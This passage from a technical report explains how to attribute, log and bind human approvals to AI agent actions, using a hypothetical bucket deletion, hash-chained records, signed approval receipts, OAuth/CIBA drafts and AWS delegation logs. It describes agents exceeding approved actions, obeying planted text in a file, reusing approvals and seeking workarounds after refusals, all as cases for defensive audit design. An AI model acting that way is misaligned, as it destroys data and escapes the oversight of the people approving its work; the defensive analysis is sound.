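The result doesn't include deleting a bucket, so the system would refuse the call. SARC would have prevented the incident, but only if the tool had enforced the chain's authority rather than the broader permissions of "agents-prod".

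Besanson also requires the records of a task to form a tree, with each agent's actions recorded under the agent that assigned the work. If the migration agent wrote only a summary, such as "the bucket was removed", the investigator could not connect Ben to the instance that acted. The tree serves the same purpose as the parent links between delegations. But the six parts include neither a delegation ID nor a credential, so if Ben had two migrations running through the same agents, their call chains would be identical and only their places in the tree would distinguish them.

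SARC comes with a program that checks the records against the system's declared rules. For each action, it verifies that the system checked every applicable rule at a suitable point, responded as the rule required, and recorded a valid chain. The number of checks grows with the number of actions times the number of rules, so 1,000 actions and 12 rules need about 12,000 checks. Besanson ran the program on every trace from a simulated procurement task. However, it can't tell whether the records match what happened, so if the system wrote Ana's name instead of Ben's and Ana had the necessary permissions, the record could pass.

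### Trusting the gateway and its records

The gateway records only the calls that pass through it. For those calls, the investigator has to trust whoever runs the gateway, because the gateway holds the shared key and writes the name in each record. An administrator could delete a bucket and record the deletion under Ben's delegation. AWS's log would show the deletion under the shared identity, so the investigator couldn't use it to check the name.

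When AWS operates the gateway, the company has to trust AWS instead. AWS marks the calls its own MCP servers make, and callers can't forge these markers. If the company runs its own server, the server's code has to add the markers, and the company must trust that nobody has modified that code. AWS's markers only distinguish agents' actions from people's, so the company still needs a reliable record of who requested each action.

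The company can make it harder to record a false name by keeping evidence that the gateway's administrator doesn't control. If the gateway records the ID of the token it accepted for Ben, an investigator can check the login service's log to see whether the service issued that token and to which agent. A dishonest administrator would then need a real token for Ben or the help of someone who could alter that log.

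Records also need protection after the gateway has written them. Surapani and colleagues recommend storage that allows additions but no changes, and hash chains. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, which changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint also covers the previous one:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*rᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

Here *rᵢ* is a record, *hᵢ* its fingerprint and *H* the function that computes it. If someone changes Ben's name to Ana's in record 5,521, that record's fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An administrator with full access could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a system that someone else controls. If it does this every ten minutes, the administrator can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of records unnoticed.

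The company also has to decide what happens when the gateway can't save a record. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that denies the action if it can't reach the evidence store. No action then goes through the gateway without a record, but a storage failure stops every agent. Mishra and Sharad intend their gateway to observe calls rather than block them, so it buffers records and retries. A company could reasonably use the strict rule for deletions and payments and the lenient one for reads.

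### When planted text caused the deletion

If a file in "finance-exports" contained a planted sentence telling any agent that read it to remove the bucket, and clean-up instance 2 obeyed, the gateway's record would be the same, with Ben as the user and `del-88a` as the delegation.

Attributing the call to Ben is correct because the agent used his authority, which is what the delegation ID records. The ID doesn't show that Ben wanted the bucket deleted. The person who planted the sentence had no authority in the system and never called the gateway. The company also needs the link to Ben to respond to the attack, because it shows which delegation to cancel and what else the agent accessed under it.

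According to AWS, an agent may delete production data or do other damage because it misreads a request, reasons badly, follows planted instructions or uses a tool that someone has tampered with. The gateway's record could look the same in each case.

To tell these cases apart, the investigator needs to know what the agent had read. The gateway's log lists the files the agent opened under `del-88a` before the deletion, but it doesn't contain their text. The company must therefore also keep old versions of the files, Ben's original request, and the instructions the agents sent each other. The edit history of a suspicious file may show who added the sentence.

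An agent that read a file didn't necessarily act on it. Surapani and colleagues propose labelling everything that enters the model's context by its source, such as the user, a tool or a retrieved document, and tracking which sources have influenced the agent's current plan. Besanson similarly attaches a trust label to material from outside the organization. If the plan to delete the bucket depended only on Ben's instructions, planted text becomes an unlikely explanation. If it also depended on an outside document, the investigator can examine that document, but if the model has read ten documents, the investigator may be unable to rule out any of them.

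Surapani and colleagues also describe a system that records what each step depended on and can rerun selected steps. An investigator could use it to repeat the agent's decision in a test environment, with and without the suspicious file. A model's output can vary from run to run, so one repetition proves little. If the agent deleted the bucket in nine of ten runs with the file and in none of ten without it, that would be strong evidence that the file caused the deletion.

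A sudden change in behaviour can show which cases deserve this effort. Mishra and Sharad describe an agent told to summarize quarterly sales. It reads the sales figures and customer records, then opens a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a large chat channel. Their method would flag the last two steps because the agent started using more sensitive data and sharing it without new authorization. An overeager agent might do the same thing without planted text, so they don't present this as a test for such text.

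The agent may also have saved the planted text before the task began. Some agents keep notes between sessions, and Surapani and colleagues warn that text from an untrusted source can return later as if it were the agent's own trusted memory. If clean-up instance 2 had saved the sentence while working for Ana in October, the gateway's records of Ben's delegation in November wouldn't include the file it came from. The investigator could find that file only if the agent's memory had kept the source of each note.

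## Linking a human approval to the action it allowed

When Carla approved Ben's request at 13:45, the chat application recorded her approval, perhaps as "Request 412 approved by Carla". The bucket was deleted 22 minutes later. Even if the log included Ben's name, the agent instance and the task, an investigator wouldn't know whether Carla had agreed to this deletion.

The chat record can't show which AWS calls the approval covered because it refers only to Ben's sentence and doesn't identify the calls. The chat application also doesn't mark an approval as used, so an agent that repeated the migration on Wednesday could reuse Tuesday's approval. Copying the number 412 into the gateway's log would help an investigator find the approval, but an agent could have attached the number to the wrong call.

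Someone may also have changed the saved record. Schrock (2026) points out in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* that an approval is typically a click in a workflow tool, and the tool's operator stores it in an editable database. An administrator could change "empty" to "delete" in request 412 after the incident.

Nian and colleagues list approvals among the events that agents' records often omit. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the agent's database query and the email it finally sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was following the rules or getting around them.

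### Who approves, and what they approve

Ben is the requester, Carla is the approver, and the policy owner is whoever wrote the rule that a second person must approve emptying a bucket. Surapani and colleagues assign the policy owner's role to the operator, the organization that configures the agent and sets its policies. If the rule covers emptying a bucket but not deleting one, the policy owner is responsible for that gap, not Ben or Carla. An investigator therefore needs to know which version of the rule applied at the time of the action.

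Schrock's scheme forbids the initiator of an action to approve it, but the initiator is whatever proposes the action, typically an AI agent. Read literally, the rule would stop clean-up instance 2 from approving its own call but wouldn't stop Ben, the requester, from approving it. A company that wants someone other than the requester to approve an action has to require that in its own policy.

Carla could give her approval at three levels of detail:

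| What Carla approves | Example | What the agents still decide |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | Copy "finance-exports" to the archive, then empty it | Which calls to make, and which agent makes them |
| A class of actions | Clean-up agents may delete files in "finance-exports" until 18:00 | Which files to delete, and when |
| One exact call | Clean-up instance 2 may empty "finance-exports" once | Whether to make the call before the approval expires |

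If Carla approved a plan, the investigator has to interpret it, and readers might disagree about whether removing an empty bucket was a natural last step or a violation. If she approved a class of calls, software can check whether a call belongs to it, but she won't have seen that particular call. Approving each exact call leaves the least room for argument but requires the most prompts. If the agent deleted 400 files one at a time, Carla would have to approve 400 calls. A sensible compromise is to have her approve the plan for ordinary steps and ask her again before the few that nobody can undo.

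### Binding Carla's approval to one call

Schrock's draft describes how to tie an approval to an exact call. Here is a simplified version, in which the company's tool gateway holds sensitive calls until somebody approves them:

1. At 14:05 clean-up instance 2 asks the gateway to empty "finance-exports". The gateway holds the call and describes it in a few fixed fields:

```
{
  "initiator": "clean-up-2",
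  "operation": "EmptyBucket",
  "policy": "second-person-v3",
  "resource": "finance-exports"
}
```

2. The gateway puts this description in a standard form, with the fields in a set order and no optional spaces. Otherwise two programs could write the same call differently and get different hashes.
3. It computes the hash of that text with SHA-256, a widely used hash function. Suppose the result begins with `c41e`.
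4. It prepares a statement for Carla to sign. The statement contains the hash, her identifier, the policy version, an expiry time of 14:20 and a random number that the gateway will accept only once. It also contains a hash of the text that her phone will display.
5. Carla's phone displays "Empty finance-exports: delete all 400 files and keep the bucket". She approves at 14:06, and the phone signs the statement with a private key that the gateway doesn't have.
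6. The gateway describes the call it is about to send, hashes that description and compares the result with the hash Carla signed. It also checks her signature, the expiry time and whether the random number is unused.
7. If everything is in order, the gateway marks the number as used, forwards the call and writes the approval's ID, `appr-31`, in its log next to the delegation ID.

If *a* is the call Carla approved, *b* is the call the gateway is about to send, *C* puts a call in standard form and *H* computes its hash, the comparison in step 6 is:

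*H*(*C*(*b*)) = *H*(*C*(*a*))

At 14:07 clean-up instance 2 tries to use the same approval to delete the bucket. Only the operation has changed, but that is enough to change the hash. With invented, shortened values:

| | Emptying the bucket | Deleting the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Operation in the real call | EmptyBucket | DeleteBucket |
| Hash Carla signed | `c41e…` | `c41e…` |
| Hash of the real call | `c41e…` | `07b9…` |
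| Result | Gateway forwards the call | Gateway refuses the call |

The bucket would have remained intact. If the instance tried to empty it again, the hashes would match, but the gateway would refuse the request because the random number had already been used.

Schrock's example approval is valid for 15 minutes. If Carla had given one like it at 13:45, it would have expired at 14:00, before the migration agent finished copying. She also couldn't have approved this exact call then, because nobody yet knew which instance would make it.

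### What the hash covers

The company has to choose the hashed fields carefully. If the description contained only the bucket's name, emptying the bucket and deleting it would have the same hash. If the gateway put the current time in each description, even an unchanged call would fail the check. Any field that changes over time has to keep the value it had when Carla approved the call.

A matching hash also doesn't mean that the call will have the effect Carla expected. If Ana added 200 files to the bucket at 14:06, the call to empty it would be unchanged, but the agent would delete 600 files instead of 400. Scripts create the same problem. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), approving the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py` authorizes whatever code is in that file. The company can include a hash of the script or the list of files in the description, so that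 any change to them requires a new approval.

### What the signature establishes

Carla's phone holds the private key, so a gateway administrator can't forge her signature. But the signature only shows that somebody used the key registered to Carla. Schrock relies on a separate directory to establish whose key it is, so an administrator who could replace the key in that directory could approve calls in her name.

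The single-use rule also depends on a shared record of used numbers, because two gateways with separate records could each accept `appr-31` once. The approval doesn't prove that the call ran, so an investigator also needs the gateway's record of the outcome.

Schrock considers the protection strongest when the system that carries out the action checks the approval itself. AWS's storage service doesn't check Carla's signature, so anyone who obtained credentials for "agents-prod" could delete the bucket without going through the gateway. That deletion would have no approval ID, which should at least alert the company.

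### Rich authorization requests

OAuth already has a standard way to describe an action in detail. The permission in Ben's token was "storage.delete", which covered both emptying and deleting the bucket. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), add a field called `authorization_details`, where a program can be more specific:

```
"authorization_details": [{
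  "type": "storage_change",
  "locations": ["https://storage.acme.example"],
  "actions": ["empty"],
  "identifier": "finance-exports"
}]
```

The login service shows these details to the user and requests consent. It then passes the approved details to the service that will perform the action, either inside the token or in the response when that service looks up the token.

Each of these requests covers every combination of the items in its lists, so two actions and two locations give four combinations. Allowing emptying at one location and deletion at another requires two separate objects, or the agent will also get permission to delete at the first.

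The standard doesn't define a general way to compare two requests, because each service defines the fields differently. For example, a service may treat "write" as including "read". So the company must write its own rule for deciding whether a call falls within the approved details.

It would also need to add several parts of the binding scheme, because the standard doesn't require the user to sign the details with their own key and doesn't limit the token to one use. Consent normally comes from the user whose access the program requests, and the standard has no field for a second person like Carla.

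### Asking on another device

The company could reach Carla through backchannel authentication. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA; Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes how a program can ask for someone's consent on a separate device, usually a phone. In one example, a customer uses a phone to authorize a payment at a shop's terminal.

To ask Carla for approval, the chat application would send her identifier to the login service, which would immediately return a request ID and contact her phone. Once she has signed in and consented, the application can get tokens by polling the login service, by fetching them after a notice that they are ready, or by having the service deliver them.

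The request can contain a `binding_message`, a short code or text that appears on both devices. The customer in the shop can check that the phone and the terminal both show "W4SR". Carla isn't looking at Ben's screen, so he would have to send her the code for her to match the prompt to his request. The message is optional and contains no hash of the call.

A CIBA backchannel request can include the `authorization_details` from rich authorization requests, so Carla's phone could show her the bucket and the operation. But CIBA was designed to authenticate a user, so the resulting token would ordinarily identify Carla as the user. If the agent made the call with that token, the log would list her as the requester. The company should use Ben's token for the call, keep Carla's as evidence of her approval, and record the same transaction ID with both.

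### Letting the service describe the action

An agent might describe a deletion to Carla as "final tidying". Rosomakho (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, prevents this by having the service that will perform the action write the description. The steps are:

1. The agent makes its call as usual.
2. The service decides that the call needs approval and returns a signed description with a transaction ID and an expiry time.
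3. The agent passes the description, unchanged, to the client, which could be the chat application. The client sends it to the login service.
4. The login service checks the signature, works out who has to approve, and asks that person.
5. If the person agrees, the login service issues a transaction token with the same transaction ID.
6. The agent tries the call again with this token, and the service checks that the token covers it.

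The agent can add its own explanation, but the client may treat that explanation only as advice. The approver doesn't have to be the requester, so this design suits Carla's case better than ordinary OAuth consent. AWS's storage service doesn't issue such descriptions, so the company's gateway would have to issue them.

In *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), a key in the hardware of Carla's phone signs a short-lived, single-use token that includes the text she saw. The token can be limited to one web request. *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026) separates an agent's proposal from a person's authorization and records the intent behind the action.

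These are all Internet-Drafts, not finished standards. In *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, Schrock (2026) finds that several proposed formats for agents' records reserve a field for human approval without defining what the field means. One company could enter a signature over an exact call and another could enter "yes", and both records would appear to contain an approval.

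### Temporary delegated access at AWS

In November 2025, AWS launched temporary delegation to let suppliers set up or maintain their products in a customer's account without a permanent role (AWS, 2025). A person approves the supplier's access, and the audit log marks the calls that follow. Only Amazon's own products and approved partners can request this access, so the company can't use it for its three agents.

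Suppose Ben wants to install an archiving product from an outside supplier. According to AWS's *IAM temporary delegation*, he signs in to the product, and the supplier sends AWS a request on his behalf. AWS shows him the supplier's name, its reason for asking, the permissions it wants and for how long, up to 12 hours. Ben can approve the request if he has the right to, refuse it, or forward it to an administrator, Carla.

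After Carla approves, the supplier receives a token that it can exchange for her temporary credentials. AWS's *Building your integration* explains that the supplier can repeat the exchange until the approved period ends. If Ben or Carla releases the token at 10:00 for two hours, credentials obtained at 11:40 last 20 minutes.

Carla approves a class of actions. AWS's *Understanding permissions* describes how suppliers register permission templates with AWS in advance and fill in details, such as a bucket's name, for each request. The supplier can do only what both the template and Carla's own permissions allow. Within those limits, it can make any number of calls without asking her again.

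AWS's *CloudTrail* (2025) includes a sample record of such a call. These are the relevant parts:

```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "sessionContext": {
    "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "Admin" }
  },
  "invokedByDelegate": { "accountId": "444455556666" }
}
```

The supplier uses the approver's credentials, so the main identity in the record is the administrator's role. Only the `invokedByDelegate` field shows that an outside company made the call. An investigator who overlooked it could conclude that Carla made changes she had only approved.

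The field contains the supplier's account number and nothing else. AWS keeps more information in a separate record of the request, whose fields appear in AWS's *DelegationRequest*:

| Information | In the sample record of the call | In the record of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's AWS account | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier's employee or agent | No | No |
| Person who started the request | No | Yes |
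| Approver | Only through the role used | Yes |
| Approved permissions and duration | No | Yes |
| Reason for the request | No | Yes |
| Request ID | No | Yes |

The record of the call doesn't include the request ID, so an investigator has to match the call to an approval by supplier, role and time. This works if there was only one request. If Carla approved two overlapping requests from the same supplier, one for Ben and one for Ana, and both allowed the call, those details wouldn't show which approval the supplier used.

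The investigator also has to check the request's status, because a name in the approver field doesn't prove that the person approved the request. In a sample from AWS's *ListDelegationRequests*, the approver is Admin but the status is "REJECTED". AWS eventually deletes expired requests, so the company should copy them to its own long-term records.

The supplier can keep access after the approved period ends if the request allows it to use its temporary access to create a permanent role. AWS describes `invokedByDelegate` as marking calls made with temporary access, so it probably won't appear on the supplier's later calls under that role.

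### How carefully people approve

Linking a call to Carla's approval is less useful if she approves everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who get many prompts stop paying close attention to them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

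Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% figure doesn't prove carelessness. People may also reject a plan because they want a better one, not because it is dangerous. But Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which the text of one prompt was replaced partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

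The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than Carla, so she might do better. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the gap is large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

Adding a second approver may help less than a company hopes. If each approver misses 86.4% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, the pair would miss about 75% (0.864²) and catch about 25%. Two tired colleagues who trust each other would probably catch fewer.

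People without a software background also often approve agent actions they never requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Excluding a fairly harmless call to an airport, which 88% allowed, they approved 66 of 204, or about 32%. About 35% let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet.

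Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. Yan didn't assign everyone in this group at random, and they saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", so any difference from the other groups may not be due to the standing rules alone. But participants in every group reported similarly high control, including the group that let the most unrequested actions through.

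An approver's feeling of control and a long run of approvals are therefore both poor evidence of careful review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. It also notes that agents look for another way to complete a task after a refusal. A company should record refusals too, because an approved call may be an agent's second attempt at something Carla had just refused.

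Sometimes no person sees the call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. When a standing rule or an automated check lets a call through, the log should name that rule or check. Writing "approved by Carla" because she once clicked "always allow" would falsely imply that she reviewed the call.

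### If Carla didn't understand what she approved

Suppose Carla's phone had displayed this command instead of a plain description:

```
aws s3 rb s3://finance-exports --force
```

The approver recognizes the bucket's name, assumes the command will only empty it, and approves. But "rb" stands for "remove bucket", and "--force" deletes the files first. The hash matches and the signature is valid, so the command runs and deletes the bucket.

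The investigator can correctly record that Carla approved the call. Carla can't easily claim that nobody asked her or that the agent changed the command afterwards. But Schrock states that a receipt doesn't establish that the approver understood the request. The company's rule was meant to ensure that a second person knew what would happen and agreed to it, and that didn't happen here. The policy owner who chose an unreadable prompt shares responsibility for the result.

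The saved display text helps the investigator judge what Carla could reasonably have understood. If it read "Permanently delete the bucket and all 400 files", her claim of a misunderstanding would be much weaker. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action is reversible and asking for extra confirmation when it isn't. The company could also record when the prompt appeared and when Carla answered. An approval after two seconds would suggest that she hadn't read much, although an answer after two minutes might only mean that she had been away from her screen.

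The company can also test its approvers as Anthropic did. The gateway could occasionally show Carla a request she should refuse, without connecting it to a real call. If she refused nine of ten such requests over a year, an investigator could reasonably treat her approval as evidence that she had really checked the request. If she refused only one of the ten, the company would know that its second-person rule provided very little protection.
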